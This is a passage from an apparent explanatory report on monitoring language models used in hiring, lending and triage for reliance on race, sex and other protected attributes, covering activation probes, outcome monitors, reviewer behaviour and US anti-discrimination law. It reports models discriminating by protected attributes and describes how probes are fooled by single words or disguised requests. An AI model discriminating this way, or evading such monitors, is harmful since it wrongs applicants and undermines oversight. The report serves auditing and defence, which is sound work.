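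In practice, testers can check an alarm with a matched-pair rerun, which runs the model again on the same application with signs of the protected attribute changed. But if the model marked a woman down for playing softball, as a proxy for her sex, and the rerun changes only her name, the tester will record a correct alarm as false. A monitor's measured false-alarm rate therefore shows how often it disagrees with the reference test, which may differ from how often it is wrong.

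An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants are women, the 200 decisive cases divide evenly between the sexes, and the monitor wrongly flags 9% of women and 1% of men. The overall rate is still 5%, but only 15% of the alarms about women are right (80 of 521), compared with 62% of those about men (80 of 129). Women would wait longer for an answer, and reviewers would learn to dismiss alarms about them. A badly placed midpoint could easily cause this by making one group look further from neutral than it is.

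Measuring the false-alarm rate for each group takes more data than many employers have. If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* fair decisions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 fair decisions without a false alarm for every group, and ideally for combinations such as older Black women. Most of these decisions will have to be on invented test applications.

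### Probes for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a probe that needs little compute behaves under a strict threshold. The researchers trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. They tested the probes, which read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, on six outside datasets.

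For each token, the best type of probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations, while a separate language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion to read the same text. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language models of that size. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%.

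With those figures, the hiring example would produce 86 true alarms and 98 false ones, so fewer than half would be right. Half of the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, so at the same error rates about 98% of alarms would have been right. An employer can therefore learn very little about how often its own alarms would be right from a supplier's reported accuracy on a balanced test set.

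The same problem affects the probe's score when an employer reads it as a probability. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the cases it scores at 0.9 are positive. If a probe is calibrated on half-positive data and then used where 2% of cases are positive, only about 16% of the cases it scores at 0.9 will be positive. McKenzie and colleagues found poor calibration even on balanced data. Their probes mostly underestimated the stakes, and did particularly badly on mental-health conversations.

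Single words could mislead the probes. One probe classified a question about leaving with a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency". Jokes lowered the score, and so did hiding a request for help with harassment behind a request for a Barcelona itinerary. The words "women's shelter" on a man's résumé might similarly mislead a hiring probe.

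In their summary, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the place of use raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. They could have GPT-4o label such examples by reading the text, and its labels matched human ones 86.7% of the time. But nobody can label reliance on a protected attribute by reading a résumé, so an employer would have to run matched-pair tests. Half of the 256 examples were positive, and if a protected attribute is decisive in 2% of decisions, finding 128 positives would mean testing about 6,400 applications.

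### Two-stage monitoring

When a probe uses little compute but is inaccurate, the usual remedy is a second check. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that operators often pair probes with a language model that re-examines flagged text. In hiring, the second check would be a matched-pair rerun or a full neutralise-and-rerun.

Suppose the first stage has a loose threshold that catches 95% of the 200 decisive cases and wrongly passes on 20% of the rest. It sends 190 true and 1,960 false cases to the second stage. If the second stage confirms 90% of the true cases and 2% of the false ones, it raises 171 true alarms and 39 false ones, so 81% of alarms are right. This assumes the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same misleading word, the second stage filters out far fewer false cases.

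McKenzie and colleagues tested a version in which the probe forwards the cases closest to its median score to a second model, and the system averages the two scores. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored only the 40% of cases forwarded to it, the system performed about as well as that model did alone on all the cases. They would not recommend the median rule for deployment. When half of the cases are positive, the median falls roughly where the probe is least certain. When only 2% are positive, nearly all the cases around the median are fair decisions, so a hiring monitor should forward its highest-scoring cases instead.

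In hiring, the two-stage monitor saves little on computing. Six altered copies cost 0.9 cents per applicant, so testing all 10,000 applicants costs about $90, and testing only the 2,150 that the probe forwards costs about $19. Reviewers' time costs far more. At 15 minutes per alarm, reviewing the one-stage monitor's 650 alarms would take about 160 hours, and reviewing the two-stage monitor's 210 would take about 53.

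The second stage must also be able to detect what the first stage found. A name swap would dismiss the alarm in the softball player's case every time, so the combined system would be worse for her than the probe alone.

### What many weak scores can establish

A score too noisy to trust for one applicant can still be informative when averaged over thousands. If the errors in individual scores are independent and have a standard deviation *s*, the average of *n* scores has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. Suppose the model's reliance on sex lowers women's margins by 0.05 on average, and *s* is 0.5. The effect is then only a tenth of the typical error in one woman's score. Averaging over 10,000 women reduces the standard error to 0.005, a tenth of the effect.

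An employer could then be confident that the model relies on sex for this job and prompt, without being able to identify any woman who lost an interview as a result. This confidence is enough reason to change the prompt or the model.

Pooling can also estimate how many decisions turned on sex. If the monitor flags a share *q* of all cases, rearranging the arithmetic gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

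With 650 flags in 10,000 decisions, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%, which matches the 200 cases. Chance adds an uncertainty of about 0.65 percentage points either way. An error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate more. If *f* is actually 6%, the same 650 flags give an estimate of only 0.7%.

More data does not remove an error that all the scores share. If the sex direction also encodes experience, the average over a million applicants will be very precise but still wrong. Opposite effects can also cancel in an average, as in the mortgage test, so an auditor should count positive and negative effects separately and compare both totals with those from swaps between two women's names.

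### Monitors that watch only outcomes

Some runtime monitors ignore the model's activations and track only its decisions and the groups that people belong to. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote several standard definitions of fairness as rules that software checks after each new event. The simplest is demographic parity:

|P(yes | woman) − P(yes | man)| ≤ ε

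With ε = 0.1, the monitor raises an alarm when the two acceptance rates differ by more than ten percentage points. Conditional statistical parity compares acceptance rates within a legitimate category, such as applicants for the same job, because women and men may apply for each job at different rates. Equalized odds compares error rates. People who would have done well should have about the same chance of acceptance whichever group they belong to, and so should people who would not have done well.

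Early results jump around, so the monitor mixes in a prior guess γ with a weight κ:

estimated rate = (accepted + γκ) / (applicants + κ)

With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, two rejections in a row give an estimate of 46% instead of zero. In a simulation with these settings, a company hired 50% of men and 20% of women. The monitor began raising constant alarms after about time point 85 and raised none when the company hired 50% of each group.

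Checking equalized odds takes longer because the outcomes must be known first. Baumeister and colleagues replayed data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A high-risk prediction counts as false only after two years without a new offence. After those two years, the monitor took less than a month to find the gap in false positives between Black and White defendants. An employer could not run this check on applicants it rejected, since it never learns how they would have performed.

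*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) turned this work into a tool with live plots and a shorter notation. The researchers used it to track how Google Play moderated content in December 2025. Software alone handled over 90% of reported Italian and English items throughout the month, but the share for German often fell below 80% and approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suspect a shortage of fluent moderators in some languages, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

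*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that report each estimate as an interval with a confidence level, and update both in less than a millisecond. A *pointwise* guarantee means that at any one moment the interval has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value. A *uniform* guarantee means there is a 95% chance that every interval the monitor ever reports contains the true value. An employer that checks the dashboard daily and acts on the first alarm needs a uniform guarantee, because a pointwise monitor will almost certainly report a wrong interval at some point if it runs for long enough.

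The stronger guarantee costs precision. For one group's acceptance rate, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give these margins of error after *t* decisions, where δ is the permitted chance of error:

pointwise: √(ln(2/δ) / 2*t*)

uniform: √(1.1 (2 ln(π ln *t* / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / *t*)

After 1,000 decisions, the margin of error on a group's rate at 95% confidence is 4.3 percentage points if it has to hold only at that moment (pointwise), and 9.4 if it has to hold at every moment of monitoring (uniform). After 10,000 decisions, the margins are 1.4 and 3.1 points. The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's rate.

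These formulas assume that the underlying rate stays the same. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can guarantee anything about a system's long-run outcomes without an assumption about how the system changes, because a lender that has refused everyone so far might start approving everyone tomorrow. They also warn that runs of similar cases can mislead a monitor that treats decisions as independent. If an employer fills all its warehouse jobs first and its nursing jobs later, such a monitor may report with high confidence a bias that would even out over the year.

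An outcome monitor and a reliance monitor would each catch many problems that the other misses. An outcome monitor can reveal a postcode rule that excludes Black borrowers even if the model contains no representation of race. But it needs hundreds or thousands of decisions, whereas a reliance monitor can flag the first applicant. If the gap in outcomes between groups is wide and pooled reliance is near zero, the employer should examine its criteria and proxies. If reliance is high and the gap is narrow, the model may be treating individuals differently in ways that offset each other, or favouring one group enough to cancel a disadvantage from elsewhere.

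Outcome monitors need group labels, which employers may not hold. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not consider it. To study fairness there, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) had to infer gender from first names. This method worked well for the 94.5% of people whose names it could classify, but it would be much less reliable for race and useless for most disabilities.

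### Responses to a flag

| Response | What happens to the applicant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralise and rerun | The new answer replaces the old one | A faulty edit changes outcomes with nobody checking |
| Send to a person | A reviewer decides | The reviewer may simply follow the model, or the alarm |
| Hold the decision | Nothing goes out until another check is complete | Delay, which falls mostly on the group with more false alarms |
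| Log for audit | The original decision stands | It comes too late for this applicant |

Neutralising is the fastest response, and it has closed most of the gap between groups in hiring tests. But when the monitor counts reliance as decisive if neutralising changes the answer, every false alarm becomes a wrongly changed decision, which would affect 490 people in the first example. An employer that trusts the edit enough to act on it automatically could neutralise every application and treat everyone alike, so it has little reason to wait for alarms. The law may also restrict changing a decision for this reason.

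Outcome monitors have their own automatic response, which Cano and colleagues call enforcement, in which the software overrides decisions to keep a rate within a target range. Under their simplest rule, the software gives a yes whenever the running rate is at or below the target and a no otherwise, regardless of the merits of the case. More careful versions intervene as little as possible, but they still base each override on the running totals, not on evidence that the model treated that person unfairly.

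Holding a decision works for hiring and most lending, where a day's delay does little harm. In triage, a delay could be dangerous, so the hospital should act on the more urgent of the two levels while a nurse checks.

Logging is worthwhile whatever else happens, because pooled analysis depends on it. The log should include the scores of unflagged decisions, and the employer should rerun a random sample of those decisions after altering the cues. Otherwise it won't know how many cases the monitor misses.

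If a quarter of a monitor's alarms are correct, it makes sense to hold each flagged decision, run a second automated check, and send the cases that check doesn't clear to a person. Reliance on a protected attribute can also win someone an interview, and an employer will miss those cases if it reviews only rejections, as it will be tempted to do.

### Do reviewers correct a biased model?

Often they do not. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group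 that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one. They had favoured women without advice, but favoured men when advised by the generic model. They followed the grades only loosely, choosing the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the grades differed clearly, yet this modest influence was enough to reverse their bias. In later interviews, participants asked for more guidance on when to override the model.

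Other experiments had similar results. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people chose the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time, although they chose equally across groups without AI. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants worked with either direct recommendations or a design that had them weigh hypotheses. Recommendations made people accept weaker evidence, even though overall performance was the same, and experts were just as susceptible as novices.

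The best counter-evidence comes from real work at Jobindex, where Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs. If recruiters had automatically contacted the software's top candidates, women's chance of contact would have been 70% of men's. It was 81% when recruiters ignored the list and searched for themselves, and 85% when they looked at the list first and then searched. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly by how hard the job seemed, so the difference between 81% and 85% may reflect the jobs rather than the list. Unlike Gaudeul's professionals, who saw each applicant's gender and had only two people to choose from, these recruiters could not see names, photographs or gender and were free to look for other people.

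A general warning about a system is different from an alarm about one decision. The closest test of such an alarm is *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a parole experiment that showed people a visual explanation of the AI's potential ethnic bias while they were deciding. It found that fairness improved.

The wording of an alarm matters too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or police to a mental-health crisis. Biased recommendations made both groups choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same kind of advice came as a descriptive flag.

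People may have resisted those flags by giving them little weight, and they might do the same with a correct alarm from a reliance monitor. Even so, when three alarms in four are false, an alarm that describes what happened ("the score rose by 0.6 when sex was neutralised") seems safer than one that tells a reviewer to overturn the decision. The reviewer should also assess the file before seeing the model's answer, and the queue should include some unflagged files so that reviewers can't assume every file in it was flagged.

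### Who could run the monitor

An employer that uses a closed model through an API (a connection for sending requests and receiving answers) never receives the activations, so it depends on the developer to run the monitor. Many employers are one step further from the developer because they buy screening software from a vendor that rents the model.

The developer has access to the model's internals but lacks much of the context. It may not know that a request is a hiring decision, what threshold the employer applies to the answer, or whether a person later changed the result. A useful monitor would need the employer or vendor to mark which requests are hiring decisions and supply test applications, and the developer to return a reliance score with each answer. The developer could also pool scores from many employers to test for reliance on groups too small for any one employer to test. But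 it would be measuring discrimination by its own product, so someone independent would need to check the monitor's threshold and error rates.

An employer that runs a downloadable model, or pays a hosting company to run one, can arrange all this itself, but doing so takes engineering work. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, reading activations at every token is practical only when the probes are built into the software that serves the model. A hiring monitor that reads one position and reruns a few layers is less demanding, but standard serving software may not support editing activations.

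People without access to a model's internals can use matched-pair tests and outcome monitors, which need only inputs, answers and group labels. Baumeister's and Henzinger's monitors treat the decision system as a black box, so a bank or regulator with access to the records could run one without the developer's cooperation.

Internal access also creates a privacy risk. McKenzie and colleagues caution that probes for sensitive attributes, such as users' vulnerabilities, could make surveillance and manipulation easier. A developer that ran this monitor would be estimating the race, sex and disability of every applicant whose application its servers processed, including those who had chosen not to disclose them. The contract would need to specify who may see those estimates and when the developer must delete them.

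## What would such a monitor prove under US anti-discrimination law?

A monitor could help show that a protected attribute changed the outcome of a decision. A disparate-treatment claim also requires intent, and it is unclear what intent means when a model makes the decision. Neither reliance nor decisive reliance measures disparate impact. Federal agencies stopped bringing disparate-impact cases over credit in 2026, so evidence of what a model used has become more useful, including to people who sue the company that collected it.

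### But-for causes and motivating factors

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court set out the usual test of causation in discrimination law. An employee's sex is a but-for cause if changing it, and nothing else, would have changed the outcome, even if other factors contributed. An employer that rejects a woman partly for her sex and partly for a career gap can't escape liability by pointing to the gap.

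Decisive reliance is close to the *Bostock* test but makes a slightly different comparison. A court asks what would have happened to a man, whereas neutralising moves the applicant only to the midpoint between men and women. Suppose a woman has a margin of −0.8, and her sex lowers it by 0.6 relative to the midpoint. Neutralising raises her margin to −0.2, so she is still rejected and the monitor records no decisive reliance. Moving her to the men's average would raise her original margin by about 1.2, to +0.4, and she would get an interview. The margin at the men's average matters more for the *Bostock* test, so a monitor meant to produce evidence should report both margins.

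Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, also has an easier test. Under a 1991 amendment, an employer violates Title VII if race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if there were other motives. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can still order it to change its practices and pay legal fees, but can't award damages or a job. A woman whose score the model lowered because of her sex, but who would have been rejected regardless, might therefore win her case without receiving damages or the job.

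Other laws require a but-for cause. The Supreme Court held this for age discrimination at work in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) and for Section 1981, a civil-rights law that covers race in contracts, in *Comcast* (2020). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes the same view of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026).

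| Law | Where it applies | Influence the attribute must have had | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | Motivating factor; damages only if the employer can't show it would have decided the same way | Reliance, or decisive reliance for damages |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment, from age 40 | But-for cause | Decisive reliance |
| Section 1981 | Contracts, including jobs and loans | But-for cause | Decisive reliance |
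| ECOA | Credit | But-for cause, according to the Office of Legal Counsel | Decisive reliance |

Title VII sets no minimum size for a motivating factor, which makes the standard hard to apply to a neural network, whose score changes slightly when almost anything in the input changes. An expert would have to show that sex changed the score more than replacing one woman's name with another does.

A disparate-impact case starts from groups' selection rates, so an employer can lose one even if its model doesn't rely on sex at all, for example because the model rejects everyone with a career break. Neutralising could matter later in the case, because an employer that proves its practice is necessary still loses under Title VII if the applicant identifies an equally effective alternative that does less harm to the group and the employer refuses to adopt it. A neutralised version of the same model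 might be such an alternative, but Karvonen and Marks did not test whether their neutralised models chose better or worse employees.

### Does a model's use of race count as its operator's intent?

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that ECOA applies only when a protected characteristic is a "conscious factor" in the lender's decision, and that it would be odd to say a lender discriminated because of something it didn't know about. On this narrow reading of intent, a lender would probably not have broken the law if its model picked up race from applicants' names without the lender's knowledge.

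The argument is harder to apply to language models. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that a decision made without taking account of race would have been the same if the applicant's race had been different. That holds for a loan officer whose files don't reveal anyone's race, but it may not hold for a lender whose model reads names. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, changing the name sometimes changed the outcome, though nobody had instructed the model to consider race. Such a lender can be unaware of race while race changes its decisions, and the opinion's reasoning doesn't settle whether the lender's unawareness or the effect of race should count.

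The opposing view is that a company answers for the criteria it applies, whatever its motives. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment even though the company said it was protecting unborn children. A model that lowers people's scores because of their sex looks like a rule of this kind, although nobody wrote the rule down. That difference may matter, because Johnson Controls knew its own policy. And in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not just going ahead while knowing about that effect.

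Proxies raise the same problem. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral characteristic because it expects that characteristic to track a protected one. Its example, borrowed from employment, is an employer that targets workers with a certain pension status because it assumes they are older. But if a model learns by itself to mark down softball players, nobody at the company has picked that characteristic for its link to a protected one.

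A monitor would change what the employer knows. Before the first alarm, an employer can truthfully say it did not know that the model relied on a protected attribute. After a year of confirmed alarms about the same job, continuing to use the model looks much more deliberate. Under *Feeney*, that might still fall short of intent. Under the *Johnson Controls* approach, the model's reliance on the attribute would be the employer's own rule, and the employer would now know about it. No appellate court appears to have decided the point for a language model. The better view is probably that knowingly keeping a model that treats people differently by race is disparate treatment, because the individual applicant's race changes the result, whereas the veterans' preference in *Feeney* treated male and female veterans alike.

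### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised an "effects test" for almost 50 years. Under this test, a neutral lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender could meet its business need in a less harmful way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on April 22, 2026. Neutral criteria now violate Regulation B only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting people because of a protected characteristic.

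The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, while Title VII also forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers because of their race, and the Fair Housing Act has a similar phrase. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and several argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that disparate-treatment law still covers proxies and pretexts, and that the effects test could burden AI developers.

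The Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion about ECOA on June 12. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had asked for that opinion, followed on August 7, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the commission commits to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims in any context. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims under ECOA, and will examine whether neutral policies hide discriminatory intent. The FTC also agreed to loosen some obligations it had imposed on car dealers in earlier cases.

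In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in 1991, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has instead withdrawn from enforcing it. In January 2025 it took down its guidance on AI in hiring, and in September 2025 an internal memo told staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact. Workers can still bring their own disparate impact suits. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, which the FTC quotes, the Justice Department argues that the government may not constitutionally "coerce employers" into employment decisions motivated by race. Such opinions guide the executive branch but don't bind courts.

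Two lawsuits challenge the new Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in Washington on May 27. One plaintiff provides statistical analysis to banks and another develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor later reported that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, so it has been in force since July 21, and that the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal district court in Boston on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

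Lenders are still subject to some disparate-impact law. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

These changes make evidence of actual use more important, especially for credit cards, car loans and other credit outside housing. A gap in approval rates could once start a federal investigation of a lender's model. Now it is at most a clue to intentional discrimination. Investigators can look for revealing emails or remarks from a human loan officer, but a model leaves none, and the written reasons for its decisions often omit factors that mattered. Matched-pair tests and internal readings are among the few remaining ways to show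 that race affected a refusal. If the Office of Legal Counsel is right about awareness, though, that is only half of what must be proved.

The evidence could also help people who are not usually thought of as victims of hiring discrimination. Most of the recent audits that found a difference found that language models favour women and Black candidates. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups face no higher standard under Title VII than anyone else. A White man rejected by a model that gave a bonus for a Black-associated name could therefore use the monitor's log as evidence, as any other plaintiff could.

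### Lending

A lender that refuses a loan must give its specific principal reasons, and Regulation B requires those reasons to describe the factors it actually considered. If race decided the refusal, a letter that mentions only the applicant's debts is inaccurate, and mentioning race would admit a violation, so the lender has to withhold the refusal and decide again. It normally has 30 days from a completed application, which is plenty of time for a second check. The lender should be wary of copying a language model's explanation into the letter, since that explanation may leave out the decisive factor.

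Age needs different treatment from race or sex. The revised commentary on Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as a variable if age doesn't count against an elderly applicant, and it lets any credit system favour the elderly. An alarm for every decision that relied on age would flag lawful decisions. A useful monitor would raise an alarm when age counted against an elderly applicant, and would separately check whether the lender's system may consider age at all.

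No other protected characteristic may be a variable in a scoring system. The CFPB's commentary adds that such systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment problems. That assumption is fair for a scorecard with a dozen fixed inputs, but much less safe for a language model that receives the applicant's name, because the model can represent race internally even though the lender never entered it as a variable.

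Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race or sex, except for mortgages, where lenders must record both for monitoring purposes. Matched-pair tests avoid this difficulty because the applicants are invented. A live monitor is more likely to face it because it places a real applicant between Black-associated and White-associated names, which amounts to estimating race. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

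In a statement, the FTC called the common method of inferring race from surname and address "sordid" and cited criticism of its high error rates for racial minorities. A race probe makes a similar inference, so a lender using one could expect similar criticism. The lender could reduce this risk by discarding the probe's reading of race and storing only the change in the margin after neutralisation.

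Regulation B also bars a lender from considering information that it may use only for a self-test when it evaluates creditworthiness. An automatic correction is therefore riskier than a separate compliance check, because it would feed the estimate of race into the loan decision.

A self-test is a study that a lender designs specifically to check its compliance with ECOA. The results can be privileged, meaning that agencies and applicants can't obtain them for use in a case. The privilege covers only information that can't be derived from loan or application files. Results from a pre-launch matched-pair test with invented applicants fit this condition well, but a live monitor's readings probably don't, because anyone with the model could recreate them from the application. The lender must also take corrective action if the test reveals a likely violation, and it loses the privilege if it relies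 on the results in its own defence, so it can't disclose only the favourable ones.

### Health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule issued in 2024 applies it to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include a language model that ranks emergency patients. Since May 2025 the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose input variables or factors measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Hospitals must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

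The drafters were evidently thinking of formulas with a race term, such as older equations for kidney function. A model that reads a nurse's notes may have no race term, so a hospital could argue that the duty to identify tools doesn't apply to it. That argument would be weak if the hospital's own probe showed that the model inferred race from the notes. The rule's general ban on discriminating through such tools applies whether or not the duty to identify them does.

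The rule doesn't require hospitals to remove every protected attribute. Sex and age are often medically relevant, so decisive reliance on them would prove little by itself. A hospital that limited its alarms to medical complaints where sex and age shouldn't matter, and investigated each alarm, would have decent evidence that it made reasonable efforts.

### Hiring

The best-known case about AI in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday after employers that used its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over.

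A reliance monitor would have been most useful for the claim Mobley lost, because the surviving claims depend mainly on how often different groups were rejected. However, the ruling on agency affects what evidence a plaintiff can get. An employer may have only the model's outputs to hand over, but if the vendor is also a defendant, the plaintiff can demand evidence from a company with much more direct access to the model.

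State and city rules mostly concern outcomes, testing and notice:

| Rule | What it requires | How a reliance monitor would fit |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | A yearly independent audit of selection rates by sex and race, published, with notice to candidates | It would not replace the audit |
| California civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems; four years of records | It would count as evidence of testing, and its logs would probably fall under the retention rule |
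| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment, in force since January 2026 | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect, or of postcodes as a proxy for protected classes; notice to workers | It could help detect proxies, but a clean reading would be no defence to a discriminatory effect |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act, postponed in 2025 to June 30, 2026 | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | It could help show reasonable care |

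New York's audit divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 30% of women and 40% of men are selected, the women's ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. The audit compares only group rates, so it would miss reversals that cancel out, like most of those in GPT-oss-120b.

California's regulations are the most important for a company deciding whether to build a monitor. They make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence. Also relevant are how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it.

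Colorado's act is the least settled. The legislature has already moved its start date, and in December 2025 the president criticised the act by name in an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. An employer should check which version applies before designing a monitor around it.

### Logs as a defence and as evidence

A company that monitors its model creates a record of every decision that race or sex may have influenced. Plaintiffs can usually obtain such records before trial, and deleting them once a lawsuit is foreseeable can lead to court sanctions. A company may therefore reasonably wonder whether monitoring would leave it worse off.

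The monitor's log could protect an employer from punitive damages. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer's good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII can shield it from such damages for its managers' decisions. An employer that investigated the monitor's alarms and changed its prompt would have a good argument for this protection, while one that ignored them would look recklessly indifferent. Courts setting punitive damages under ECOA similarly consider how far a lender's violation was intentional.

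False alarms make the record look worse than the facts. In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants, 160 of the monitor's 650 alarms were correct, but a plaintiff's lawyer would start with the 650. The employer needs to record what the second check found for each alarm. It also needs to set its threshold and procedure before the first live decision, so that nobody can accuse it of adjusting them to suit the results.

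Avoiding knowledge of whether a model relies on protected attributes reduces legal risk only under some laws. If the Office of Legal Counsel is right about ECOA, a lender that never looks inside its model is safer from a federal claim than one that looks and does nothing, which gives lenders a perverse incentive not to look. But ignorance is not a defense to a disparate-impact claim under Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, and in California a lack of testing can count against the employer. A company that operates nationally is probably safer if it monitors its model and acts on the results than if it ignores the results or doesn't monitor at all.

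### Changing a flagged decision

In 2003 the city of New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had done well on the exams sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them. An employer may throw out test results for this reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

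Lenders say they now face the same bind in New Jersey. In December 2025 the state adopted a disparate-impact rule that covers home lending and automated decision tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids, because no other approach protects them as well from liability. It also objects that challengers can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and that the lender must prove there was no less discriminatory alternative. No judge has ruled on these arguments.

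A reliance monitor doesn't resolve the lenders' problem, because a model with no measured reliance on race can still produce a wide racial gap in approval rates through credit history or minimum income requirements. According to Romero, the lawsuit lists both as practices the state has flagged. But equal approval rates would be no defence against a claim by someone refused because of their race.

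Correcting a flagged decision is easier to defend than what New Haven did. The city discarded results because of their racial pattern, without evidence that race had affected anyone's score. An employer that reverses a rejection because the model marked the applicant down for her race is undoing disparate treatment of that person. But this argument depends on the alarm being right. If three alarms in four are false, an employer that automatically reverses every flagged rejection will mostly be giving people an advantage connected to their race or sex, possibly to the detriment of another applicant. A court would be unlikely to accept such alarms as a strong basis in evidence.

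It is safer for the alarm to trigger a fresh review by someone who can't see the applicant's name or which attribute set off the alarm. The outcome then changes only if the qualifications justify it. The employer should review alarms this way whether the model's reliance on the attribute helped or hurt the applicant, and for men as well as women. Reviewing alarms only for historically disadvantaged groups would itself treat people differently by race or sex.

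### Neutralising the attribute for everyone

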